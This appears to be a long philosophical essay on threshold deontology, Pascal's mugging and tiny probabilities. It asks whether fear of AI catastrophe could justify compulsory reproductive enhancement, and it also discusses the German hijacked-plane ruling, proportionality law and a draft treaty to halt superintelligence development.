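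Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, rejects a probability threshold. He argues that deontologists can weight each reason by the probability that it applies, as ordinary decision theory does, and still hold that a person's duty not to kill is much stronger than her duty to save. He objects that a threshold lets people change the verdict by redescribing the situation. For example, a firefighter who may ignore any outcome less than 1 per cent likely could divide "the weather turns" into many kinds of bad weather, each below 1 per cent, and so ignore them all. In *In dubious battle* (2018), he also rejects a "beyond reasonable doubt" standard for killing, which he says faces "insurmountable obstacles".

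Huemer recommends the same kind of weighting. If it takes more than *T* lives saved to justify killing one innocent person, then a 4 per cent chance of killing one requires more than 0.04*T*. If we leave the skier's own life out of the sum, the woman may shoot one skier when 10 is greater than 0.04*T*, which means *T* is below 250. She may shoot both when 20 is greater than 0.08*T*, which is the same condition, so the verdicts on the single shots and on the pair always agree.

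Weighting therefore solves the problem with a fixed threshold, but it means that no right is absolute. Tarsney objects that weighting gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, restores some of it by arguing that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely he was to be innocent, because it shows him greater disrespect and makes him less secure. The weight of the wrong then increases with its probability.

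### The hijacked airliner

Germany's parliament faced a harder case, in which the people the state might kill were certainly innocent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it passed an Aviation Security Act, which took effect in January 2005. One clause let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a passenger plane, but only if the circumstances suggested that someone meant to use the plane to kill people, and if nothing else would stop it. According to DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* (2006), President Horst Köhler signed the act but urged the country's highest court to review it.

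Six people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which struck the clause down. Its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) held that the clause was incompatible with the right to life and the guarantee of human dignity "insofar as innocent people on board the aircraft would be affected". According to its press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), the court also found, as a separate ground, that the federal government lacked the power to make such a law.

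The court reasoned that passengers on a hijacked plane are already helpless victims, and that a state that kills them to save people on the ground treats them as mere objects used to rescue others. The passengers would probably die within minutes anyway, but the court held that this made no difference, because a person's dignity does not depend on how long she has left to live. The judges also rejected as unrealistic the presumption that anyone who boards a plane agrees to be shot down. The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but may do so only by means that the constitution allows.

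The Federal Constitutional Court took a different view of a plane with only hijackers on board. The hijackers have created the danger and can end it, so shooting at them holds them responsible for their own choices and does not treat them as objects. This is close to the distinction between the guilty skier and the innocent one.

The judges also noted that officials could rarely be certain of a hijacker's intentions. The crew might be unable to report what was happening, the situation on board could change quickly, and German airspace is small enough that there would be little time to check. The court accepted that people who guard against danger often have to act on uncertain predictions, but found it unthinkable that a law should let the state deliberately kill innocent people on that basis. The uncertainty counted against the clause, but the court would have rejected it even if officials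 could be certain, because it was wrong to use the passengers at all. Lepsius, a commentator on the ruling, says the court answered "definitely not" to the question of whether security concerns may override individual lives.

The judgment does contain a probability standard elsewhere, in its discussion of when the federal government may use the armed forces at home. The German headnotes in *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen § 14 Abs. 3 des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2006) extend the constitutional term "grave accident" to events that make a catastrophe almost certain. The expert medians for AI catastrophe are all far below that. The court later revisited several questions about military deployment (Federal Constitutional Court, *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse*, 2013) but left the ruling on dignity in place.

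If the court is right about dignity, compulsory enhancement is very hard to justify. A state that forced women to have enhanced children so that those children could save everyone else would be using the women, and perhaps the children, as instruments of a rescue. A defender could reply that the programme kills nobody and could save the women too. The judges also declined to decide whether citizens might owe a greater sacrifice if an attack threatened to destroy the political community itself, because a hijacking does not threaten that. Human extinction would destroy the community, so a greater sacrifice might be owed to prevent it, but the ruling leaves that open. A court that distrusted a minister's judgement about a plane already in the air would probably distrust a forecast about the 2060s even more.

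Lifting a ban on enhancement is much further from the airliner, because the state would not be using anyone.

Many people find the court's position too strict. Suppose a plane carrying 200 passengers is minutes from a stadium that holds 20,000 people, and everyone on board will die whatever the air force does. The ruling requires the state to let the plane hit the stadium if the only way to stop it is to shoot it down. A threshold deontologist can agree that using the passengers wrongs them in most circumstances, and still think that saving 100 lives for each one cut short is enough to justify shooting.

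### Doubt about the right and doubt about the rescue

The woman with the rifle knows that a shot will save ten people, but she is unsure whether it would infringe a right. The German minister knows that the passengers are innocent, so the uncertainty in that case is about whether killing them would save anyone.

Tenenbaum puts both doubts into one example. A driver can take a short cut across farmland where children play, but he would not see them from his truck. He is not permitted to take it just to sell his wheat. Now suppose he is carrying food to a famine at harvest time, when the children are almost certainly away. Then it seems he must take the short cut, and this duty can only grow stronger as the slower road becomes more likely to bring the food too late. Tenenbaum agrees that it matters how likely children are to be in the field, which concerns the right, and how likely the short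 cut is to make a difference, which concerns the rescue. But he denies that anyone should multiply these probabilities by the stakes and compare the results.

Most of the literature, including nearly everything written about the skier, concerns doubt about whether an act violates a right. Enhancement raises some of the same doubt. Selecting Nora may not have wronged her, an edit may or may not injure a given child, and the public may or may not hold any right in the human genome. Tarsney's argument covers both moral and factual doubt, so a deontologist who thought germline editing at least as likely as not to violate someone's right would have reason to refrain from it.

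But a woman whom the state forces to undergo egg retrieval has plainly had her right infringed, so the only doubt in her case is about the rescue. With the skier, the right itself is in doubt, and if he turns out to be guilty, the shot infringed nobody's right and the shooter owes him nothing. If compulsory enhancement turns out to be useless, the state has still infringed the rights of everyone it compelled, and they suffered for nothing. This is a reason to set a stricter bar for the rescue than the skier literature would suggest.

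### Threshold deontology when the rescue is uncertain

According to threshold deontology, when the outcome is certain, infringing a right is permissible if the number of lives it would save, *H*, is greater than the threshold for that right, *T*. When the infringement has only a chance *q* of saving those lives, threshold deontologists can extend the rule in at least two ways.

On the expected-harm reading, the infringement is permissible if *qH* is greater than *T*. For the example programme, *qH* is 80,000 lives, so the programme may permissibly infringe any right whose threshold is lower than that. The thresholds in philosophers' examples are often much lower.

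On the probable-success reading, the infringement must also be more likely than not to avert the harm, so *H* must exceed *T* and *q* must exceed one half. The example programme fails this test for every right, however weak, because its chance of success is 50,000 times too small. It would still fail if we counted all the other laboratories and states contributing to the same effort, because their combined chance of success is only 1 in 2,000.

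The expected-harm reading is less generous than the figure of 80,000 suggests, because *T* is the price of infringing one person's right and a programme may infringe many. If it affects *n* people, and each has a chance *p* of suffering an infringement, the condition becomes

*qH* > *npT*.

This puts both kinds of doubt into one formula, with *p* for the right and *q* for the rescue. It also assumes that the claims of different people add up, which some deontologists reject.

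Suppose the example programme involves 10,000 edited children, editing seriously injures 1 per cent of them, and 50 lives must be saved to justify each such injury. The right-hand side is then 10,000 × 0.01 × 50, or 5,000, and the programme easily passes. Now suppose the programme compels a million women. All of them suffer an infringement, so *p* is 1, and saving 80,000 lives amounts to 0.08 lives per woman. The state would be forcing twelve or thirteen women through the procedure for every life it expected to save. Few people would force even one woman through it to save a stranger, so compulsion fails even on the reading that favours it most.

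Doubling the programme's four guessed factors would raise the benefit to only 1.28 lives saved per woman, which still seems too few. Halving them would cut the total benefit to 5,000 lives, exactly the number that would be lost to the editing programme.

In these sums, a weaker right has a lower threshold, which is surely correct. It takes less to justify breaking a car window than breaking an arm, and less still than killing someone. Tarsney agrees that the force of a constraint seems to depend on how serious it is and how likely the act is to violate it. He also recognizes that accepting both points pushes a deontologist towards weighting by probability, which he would rather avoid. If the threshold varies with the strength of the right, the same forecast might justify a subsidy that puts mild pressure on parents to use reproductive enhancement but fall far short of justifying compulsion.

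### Which reading is better supported

The probable-success reading is too strict for minor rights. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the infant in the overheated car is still alive, a passer-by should smash the window at once, even though the chance is below one half. The reading also seems too strict for some weightier rights. Most people would let a state quarantine a traveller for a week if there were a 10 per cent chance that he carried a deadly plague.

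The two-skier problem also arises in reverse. Suppose two policies would each infringe a right, and each has an independent 40 per cent chance of averting a catastrophe. If a policy must be likely to succeed to justify the infringement, neither is permissible alone, but a state may adopt both because together they have a 64 per cent chance. Huemer points out that fixed thresholds can have this result: each of two acts is wrong whether or not one does the other, yet doing both is right. The expected-harm reading avoids this reversal because it has no cut-off for *q*.

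The expected-harm reading has a serious defect of its own, though, because governments could abuse it. Suppose that saving a thousand lives would justify killing one innocent person. Since extinction would kill eight billion, the expected-harm reading would allow a government to kill someone to cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 8 million. No official could measure such a reduction, and hardly anyone could refute a claim to have achieved one. The constraint against killing would still apply in ordinary emergencies, but a government could escape it by claiming to reduce the risk of extinction. Part of the problem may come from counting tiny probabilities at all, but a government could just as easily claim a reduction of 1 in 1,000 that no one could measure.

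Tenenbaum's account of intentional action suggests a further reason for doubt. A person can buy a lottery ticket in the hope of winning, but cannot win the lottery intentionally. Similarly, a state with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success can compel women to have enhanced children in the hope of saving humanity, but cannot choose to save humanity by doing so. A rule that permits infringing a right to save a great many people does not obviously permit infringing it in the mere hope of saving them. Still, his farmland case shows that he would not require certainty or any particular probability.

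Lazar also points out that people often prefer to act on probabilities they know fairly precisely, and that some philosophers think they are right to. A forced egg retrieval would certainly injure the woman, but the benefit of the example programme could be a few thousand expected lives or more than a million, and it could be negative if enhanced adults went to work for AI companies. Averaging these possibilities into a single *q* hides how uncertain the benefit is, including whether the programme would do more good than harm.

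The expected-harm reading is better supported for rights whose infringement is minor or easy to compensate. For grave infringements such as compelled medical procedures, it seems necessary to also require that the chance of success be substantial and rest on evidence the victim could examine. A threshold of one half is probably too high, as the quarantine case suggests, but nobody has derived a better number. The example programme would also fail at a threshold of 10 per cent or 1 per cent. This mixed view has some of the same inconsistencies near the cut-off as the skier case, but that is a smaller drawback than letting any forecast of extinction override every right.

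### Whether thresholds are arbitrary

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander argued in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that threshold deontologists cannot explain why the line falls where it does. If torturing an innocent person becomes permissible once it would save a thousand lives, why is the threshold not 900, or 2,000? He also noticed the perverse result that, when the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, someone could drag another person into danger and so make it permissible to use torture to save them all.

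The override argument faces a version of this problem. A government whose case for compulsory enhancement fell just short of the threshold could let AI companies take greater risks, and the added danger would then make compulsion permissible. The best reply is that people cannot justify infringing a right by pointing to a danger they chose to increase. That reply covers a government that increases the danger on purpose, but it is less clear what to say about one that merely neglected to regulate.

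The charge that the line is arbitrary has two main answers. One is that the boundary is vague. Tenenbaum describes someone who may not shoot at an attacker because a bystander is running into the line of fire. Aiming a millimetre further east makes the bystander very slightly safer, but surely does not make the shot permissible. Seriously endangering a bystander is still different from exposing her to a trivial risk. Similarly, it may be clear that torture is unjustified to save one life and justified to save a billion, even if no exact number separates the two cases.

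The other answer treats the threshold as the point where two weights balance. On Huemer's account, *T* is how much the right weighs, measured in lives. The number is hard to know, but no more arbitrary than a judgement that losing a leg is worse than losing a finger. The risk is that a right that can be outweighed looks like one more item in a consequentialist's sum. Lazar replies that the weight can be personal to the agent. Someone may have a much stronger reason not to kill than to prevent a killing by others, and so must not kill one person to stop two murders, a conclusion consequentialists ordinarily reject.

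Tarsney's derivation of 50 per cent concerns how sure someone must be that an act infringes no right, so it does not help determine how many lives would outweigh a right that the act does infringe. Threshold deontologists have no comparable derivation of *T*, but they do not need one to judge compulsory enhancement, because the policy would save an expected 0.08 of a life for each woman compelled, far below any threshold they have proposed.

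## Pascal's mugging and very small chances of saving everyone

The figure of 0.08 lives per woman counts only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. If those generations matter and could include enough people, even a tiny chance of preventing extinction can seem to outweigh any right. Philosophers often discuss this problem using an imaginary robbery called Pascal's mugging.

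In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger stops Blaise Pascal in a dark alley and demands his wallet. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to repay many times the wallet's value the next day if Pascal hands it over. The wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would repay ten times that amount. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, but Pascal answers that he is much less likely to receive 20,000 livres than 100.

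The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers and would use them to keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. The expected gain is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal always maximises expected value. He multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. He also thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good. He finds no flaw in the arithmetic, so he hands over his wallet.

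Most people think Pascal has reasoned badly. He will almost certainly lose his money, and any stranger could take more from him in the same way. However low a probability Pascal had named, the mugger could have promised enough to make up for it, so the size of the promise matters far more than the evidence that the mugger will keep it.

Pascal could refuse by assigning zero probability to the mugger keeping his promise. But Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that nobody who follows Bayes' rule can raise a probability from zero. Pascal would have to go on disbelieving the mugger even after seeing the "Seventh Dimension" the mugger claims to come from. A better reply is the one Pascal gave about the 20,000 livres, that bigger promises are less believable. If Pascal's confidence halved each time the promise doubled, the mugger would gain nothing by promising more.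 However, it is hard to show that confidence must always fall that fast.

### Whether the override argument is a mugging

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) presents a version of Pascal's mugging that doesn't involve magic. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make Earth uninhabitable within two years. The stranger adds that the brewery that makes a certain ale also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying the stranger a pint. The story is almost certainly false, but buying the pint seems worthwhile because the whole human future is at stake.

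A 5 or 25 per cent chance of AI catastrophe is too large to count as a case of Pascal's mugging. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that the worry is unlikely to apply to efforts to reduce a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, and suggests 1 in a million as a very cautious threshold. Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging in 2007, bases his own case for enhancement on a catastrophe he expects unless something changes, not on a remote possibility.

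A government deciding whether to start a programme needs to know instead the chance that the programme itself would prevent an AI catastrophe. For the example programme, this is 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the forum post's threshold and a hundred billion times the chance Pascal accepted, but the programme would still almost certainly not prevent a catastrophe.

Future generations greatly increase what the programme seems to be worth. Kosonen works out how many people could live on Earth if the population stayed at 11 billion and lives lasted 80 years. The total is about 12 trillion if humanity survives for another 87,000 years, and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ if it survives for a billion years, roughly as long as the planet will be habitable. Suppose the answer is 10¹⁶, which lies between them. Then

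10⁻⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10¹¹,

and the programme saves a hundred billion lives in expectation, where it saved 80,000 before. If the state compels a million women, that is 100,000 lives for each of them. Compulsion now passes easily on the expected-harm version of threshold deontology, although nobody has learned anything new about whether enhancement works.

The verdict could stay the same even if the evidence were much worse. With 10¹⁶ future people, a programme with a 1 in 125 billion chance of success would save as many expected lives as the example programme saves among the living. No study could distinguish such a programme from a useless one. The override argument becomes a case of Pascal's mugging when the number of future people makes up for a lack of evidence that the programme would help.

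### What future people add

We can resist the figure of 10¹¹ in two ways without changing how we treat small probabilities. One is to deny that people who never exist have a claim on anyone. The reasoning about Nora applies here too, because if humanity dies out, nobody will exist in the year 5000 to complain of not having been born. The loss of those lives may still be very bad, but the reason to prevent it is impersonal. A woman who undergoes a forced egg retrieval, by contrast, has a complaint of her own. If impersonal reasons are weaker than the claims of particular people, as McMahan and Savulescu believe, a state cannot simply add future lives to present ones and weigh the total against her right.

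The philosopher David Thorstad gives another reason for doubt. Surviving one danger leaves humanity exposed to later ones. Suppose the chance of extinction is *r* in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries. Kosonen cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. If that risk never fell, humanity could expect only five more centuries, or about 69 billion more people on her assumptions about population. The example programme would then save about 690,000 future lives in expectation. Together with the 80,000 present lives, that makes 0.77 lives saved for each woman compelled, instead of 100,000.

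Thorstad's argument is awkward for people who think the world is very dangerous. A high risk of catastrophe supports the first premise of the override argument, but if the risk stays high, there is much less future to save. In the simplest version of his model, removing all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one extra century of human life, whatever *r* is.

The common reply is that the risk is unusually high now and will fall. Someone who hopes that enhanced researchers will solve alignment permanently has some reason to expect this, because a safe superintelligence might guard against other threats. But the risk would have to fall very far, to about 1 in 730,000 per century, for us to expect 10¹⁶ future people on Earth.

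Thorstad's argument is a strong reason to distrust the largest estimates, but it does not entirely prevent Pascal's mugging, which needs only a small probability of a vast future. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that the risk will fall that far, the expected number of future people is still at least 10¹⁴, and the programme saves a billion lives in expectation.

### Ignoring small probabilities

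The most direct response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in the early 18th century, and Monton (2019) defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues that people who always maximise expected value can needlessly end up poor and close to death.

The proposal needs a cut-off, and the ones its supporters have suggested differ by a factor of up to 200 billion. According to Kosonen, the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. Monton's figure is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats getting tails at least 50 times in a row as something that will not happen.

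The table applies these cut-offs to the example programme. It also includes the higher and lower estimates from doubling or halving the programme's four guessed factors.

| Cut-off | Programme at 1 in 6,250 | Programme at 1 in 100,000 | Programme at 1 in 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | Counts | Ignored | Ignored |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | Counts | Counts | Ignored |
| Monton, about 1 in 2 quadrillion | Counts | Counts | Counts |

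Monton's cut-off is so low that it only just rules out paying the original mugger. Pascal's estimate of 1 in 10 quadrillion falls below it, but if he had said 1 in a quadrillion, he would have had to pay. Monton accepts that the right cut-off is partly subjective. That may be tolerable when a person is deciding whether to hand over his own money, but a state could hardly make a woman's rights depend on which cut-off its officials prefer.

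Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances, such as the odds in a fair lottery, from low degrees of belief that reflect uncertainty about how the world works. The example programme's 1 in 100,000 figure is mostly a degree of belief based on guesses, which is a better reason to discount it than its size alone.

The result also depends on how one groups the outcomes, as it did for Lazar's firefighter, who could split bad weather into many unlikely kinds. Barrington imagines two commanders, Boris and Doris, who may ignore any possibility less likely than 0.3 per cent. Each wants to test a missile that has a 0.4 per cent chance of going astray and killing civilians. If it strayed, Boris's missile would hit a building with 100 people inside, so he may not fire. Doris's would hit either a building with 99 people or one with 101, each with a 0.2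 per cent chance, so she may ignore both possibilities and fire, although her missile is just as dangerous as his.

An official could do the same with the example programme. Under Condorcet's cut-off, the official would count a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction between years 40 and 50. But if the official listed those ten years separately, each would have a chance of about 1 in a million, and the official would ignore them all. Opponents of the programme would therefore list the years separately, while supporters would group them together.

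Discounting can also hide dangers to the people a policy affects. In another of Barrington's cases, a clinician is allowed to ignore any risk below 1 in 500,000 of killing a patient. An ordinary dose of vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. The clinician has turned another dose bright pink by adding a chemical that raises that chance to 1 in 1 million. Both risks are below the cut-off, so the clinician has no reason to choose the ordinary dose. Similarly, Buffon's cut-off would let a state ignore a 1 in 20,000 chance of crippling each edited child, however many children it edited.

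Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a more careful version called tail discounting. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end, so dividing an outcome into smaller pieces makes no difference. But it does little to block the override argument. Kosonen argues that near-term extinction is probably not at either extreme, because there is a real chance of a better future and of a worse one full of suffering. If she is right, a state that used tail discounting could not ignore a programme that reduced the risk of extinction even slightly.

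### Many small contributions

Kosonen also shows that discounting small chances can make a group fail at something it could easily do. In her example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and humanity has many cheap defences that are each unlikely to work. Suppose there are 100,000 interceptors, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. Launching all of them would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, but a government that applied Buffon's cut-off to each interceptor would launch none. She concludes that, plausibly, people should consider what they can achieve together.

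A commenter on the forum post *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* asks why anyone should care about this collective probability, since nobody chooses for the whole group and each person can only compare the results of the options available to them. The objection is fair for a private donor who is one of millions, but weaker for a government, which decides about all of its own interceptors at once and can make agreements with other governments.

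Some philosophers cite seatbelts as everyday evidence that people already accept sacrifices for tiny chances, since wearing one on a single journey is very unlikely to save a life. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, another forum post, replies that people wear seatbelts as part of a commitment that lowers their overall risk. The habit therefore does not show that they would make a large sacrifice for a single one-in-a-million chance.

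It seems right to judge contributions together when they belong to one plan, but this helps the override argument less than it might appear to, because the infringements add up along with the benefits. The worldwide effort to which the example programme contributes a fiftieth has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing extinction. That is well above Buffon's cut-off, so the cut-off would not rule out the programmes when they are judged together. But if 50 states each compelled a million women, they would save four million present lives in expectation and compel 50 million women, which is 0.08 lives per woman, the same as for a single programme.

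### Why every theory has a cost

Ignoring small probabilities causes trouble, but so can acting on them, as Pascal did when he paid the mugger. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. This looks like an excellent trade, as does the next one, for 100 years with a probability of 0.999². The person makes 50,000 such trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of working.

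They prove that every theory of how to rank such gambles must have one of three unwelcome features. A theory is "timid" if it sometimes holds that no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. If a theory isn't timid, we can start with any certain good and repeatedly make the prize slightly less likely but enough larger that each gamble is better than the one before. After enough steps, the probability is as close to zero as we like. If the last gamble is better than the certain good, the theory is "reckless", meaning it recommends giving up something certain, however good, for a minute chance of something greater. A theory that isn't timid can avoid this only by denying that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

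Timidity also has odd results, although it sounds more sensible than Pascal's recklessness. Suppose a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of setting off a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make the machine save 10,000 lives, except in 1 per cent of the winning cases, when it will save only 999. This is obviously an improvement, and so is a further change that makes the numbers 100,000 and 998. After a thousand such changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with a probability of 9.9 per cent and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may imply that this machine is no better than the original, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10 per cent to 9.9.

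Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), accepts the reckless side. In his main case, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a minute chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson admits that he finds this conclusion counterintuitive, but he thinks we should put little trust in intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. He also argues that anyone who avoids fanaticism must let the ranking of present choices depend on remote events that those choices cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

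Monton replies to such arguments that maximising expected value works well only over many repetitions, and a person has just one short life. Wilkinson answers that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and that if enough people make long-shot bets, some will eventually succeed. This answer works better for charities than for an enhancement programme. We would need about 100,000 independent programmes like the example to expect one success, and humanity will not get that many attempts before AGI arrives.

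Fanaticism also has formal problems. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025), describes a game in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every flip. Any actual prize is finite, but the expected prize is infinite. After learning what she had won in a slightly better version of this game, a fanatic would pay $100 to exchange her prize for a new game. If she foresees this, she will pay $50 in advance to prevent the exchange, even though she could have kept her prize for free. Kosonen judges the debate inconclusive, and basing compulsion on either side would be unwise.

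### Constraints or cut-offs

Wilkinson, like Beckstead and Thomas, asks which gamble is better. Beckstead and Thomas say they are not committed to the view that people ought always to choose the best one. Someone could therefore agree with Wilkinson that a programme worth 10¹¹ expected lives is an excellent prospect and still deny that a state may force anyone to take part in it.

Under the rule Barrington proposes, an agent first rules out every act that is too likely to breach a duty, whatever good it might do, and then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value. Compulsory enhancement is certain to infringe the rights of the women it compels, so an agent with a duty not to force medical procedures on people would rule it out before counting any future lives. A mugger could not change this by promising more. The drawback is that the rule was made for absolutists, and it would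 forbid compulsion even if compulsion were sure to save humanity.

Threshold deontologists can keep the more flexible rule that a grave infringement needs a substantial chance of success, but the rule is still open to a sequence like the devil's. If a state may compel a woman in order to save ten million people for certain, it seems it may also compel her for a 99.9 per cent chance of saving a hundred million, and so on down to a negligible chance. The rule has to stop this sequence somewhere, and the exact place will look arbitrary. But the state has a reason to stop that the dying man does not, because it is gambling with someone else's life, and a larger prize does not make her sacrifice any more likely to achieve something.

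Constraints therefore protect people from this reasoning better than discounting does. Discounting removes small probabilities from every decision, so it also removes small risks to an edited child and the case for watching for asteroids. It also fails whenever the probability is just above the cut-off, as it is for the example programme when Condorcet's figure is used. A constraint applies only where someone holds a right, so people remain free to risk what is their own on a small chance of success.

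Because of that freedom, constraints would not have stopped Pascal from handing over his wallet. They also would not stop a state from spending its whole health budget on subsidies for voluntary enhancement if it believed that this would save a hundred billion expected lives. The better protection against such spending is to count the chance that enhanced adults would hasten a catastrophe, because an equal chance of harm cancels the whole hundred billion. Other uses of the money might also do as much good. Kosonen repeats a deliberately cautious estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, assuming a 0.1 per cent risk and a 1 per cent relative reduction. That 1 per cent is as much a guess as the factors used for the example programme, but safety research could produce the same benefit without compelling anyone or editing a child.

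## Halting AI development as a less restrictive alternative

The third premise of the override argument holds that no measure that intrudes less on people's rights would reduce the danger as effectively as reproductive enhancement would. One obvious alternative is to stop building the dangerous AI. In November 2025, colleagues of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty for that purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which could take decades. The paper defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

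### What the draft agreement would restrict

The agreement would cap the computation anyone may use to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP.

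Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so the owner of a smaller, unregistered cluster could not easily train a forbidden model.

The agreement would also ban research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into faster AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold every year. If that continued for four years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that now takes 81 times as much computation, and the cap would achieve little. Research on particular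 applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

Governments would check compliance using satellites, cameras, power-use measurements and up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. They would interview AI researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, a member state could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of a project that broke the rules, even in a country that had never joined.

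A halt would therefore limit rights too. Researchers would lose the freedom to pursue and publish some of their ideas, chip owners would lose some control of their property, and patients might wait longer for cures that better AI could have found. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse the monitoring for authoritarian ends, though they think a race to superintelligence is more likely to concentrate power. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, that around 70,000 people attend the leading conferences, and that about a million work for the main chip companies. A halt that the great powers accept would not interfere with any of these people's bodies, but if a state had to enforce it with airstrikes, it could kill innocent people and would be much harder to call less restrictive.

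### Proportionality and strict scrutiny

Many constitutional courts use a proportionality test to decide whether a state may limit a right. Canada's Supreme Court set out a well-known version in *R v Oakes* (1986), a case about a law that presumed anyone caught with illegal drugs meant to sell them. Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, and the German legal theorist Robert Alexy describe much the same steps:

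1. **Legitimate aim.** *Oakes* requires an objective important enough to justify overriding a constitutional right.
2. **Suitability.** The measure must have a rational connection to its aim. The Canadian drug law failed here, because possessing a small amount does not show an intention to sell it.
3. **Necessity.** *Oakes* requires a law to impair the right "as little as possible". For Barak, a measure is unnecessary if an alternative would advance the aim equally well and limit the right less.
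4. **Balance.** The benefit must be worth the damage to the right. Alexy's version is that the more a measure damages one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

These steps closely match the four premises of the override argument, so a state relying on the argument in court would have to prove most of it.

When a law burdens a fundamental right, American courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which often requires choosing the least restrictive means. Most other laws need only a rational link to a legitimate interest.

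The phrase "strict scrutiny" entered this field through *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942). An Oklahoma law let the state sterilise people convicted three times of certain felonies. Jack Skinner had stolen chickens once and committed armed robbery twice. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled in his favour, mainly on grounds of equality, because the law covered repeat thieves but exempted embezzlers. It also called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man". Enríquez notes in *The Law, Science, and Policy of Genome Editing* that two justices who wrote separately relied on due process, the constitutional protection of liberty.

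The court did not overrule *Buck v. Bell* (1927), which had allowed Virginia to sterilise a young woman on the ground that the principle behind compulsory vaccination also covered the operation. Enríquez blames that decision on judges who examined no scientific evidence. Drabiak (2022), in *Framing Germline Modifications of Human Embryos*, replies that eugenics was respected science at the time, taught in medical schools and supported by leading doctors. If she is right, judges who had asked for expert support would have found plenty. Expert enthusiasm for an enhancement programme would therefore be weak evidence that it passes the suitability step.

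### Banning enhancement and imposing it

A law that bans or imposes enhancement has to be justified to the parents whose wishes it overrides.

When a state considers lifting a ban, the test applies to the ban, because repeal takes no freedom from parents. Children's safety is at present a good reason to ban embryo editing. Even Enríquez, who supports editing to prevent deadly diseases, thinks it would be premature now. If editing became safe, licensing clinics would protect children with less interference than a total ban, which would then be harder to defend. The case for banning embryo selection is already weaker, because selection gives the child so little to complain about.

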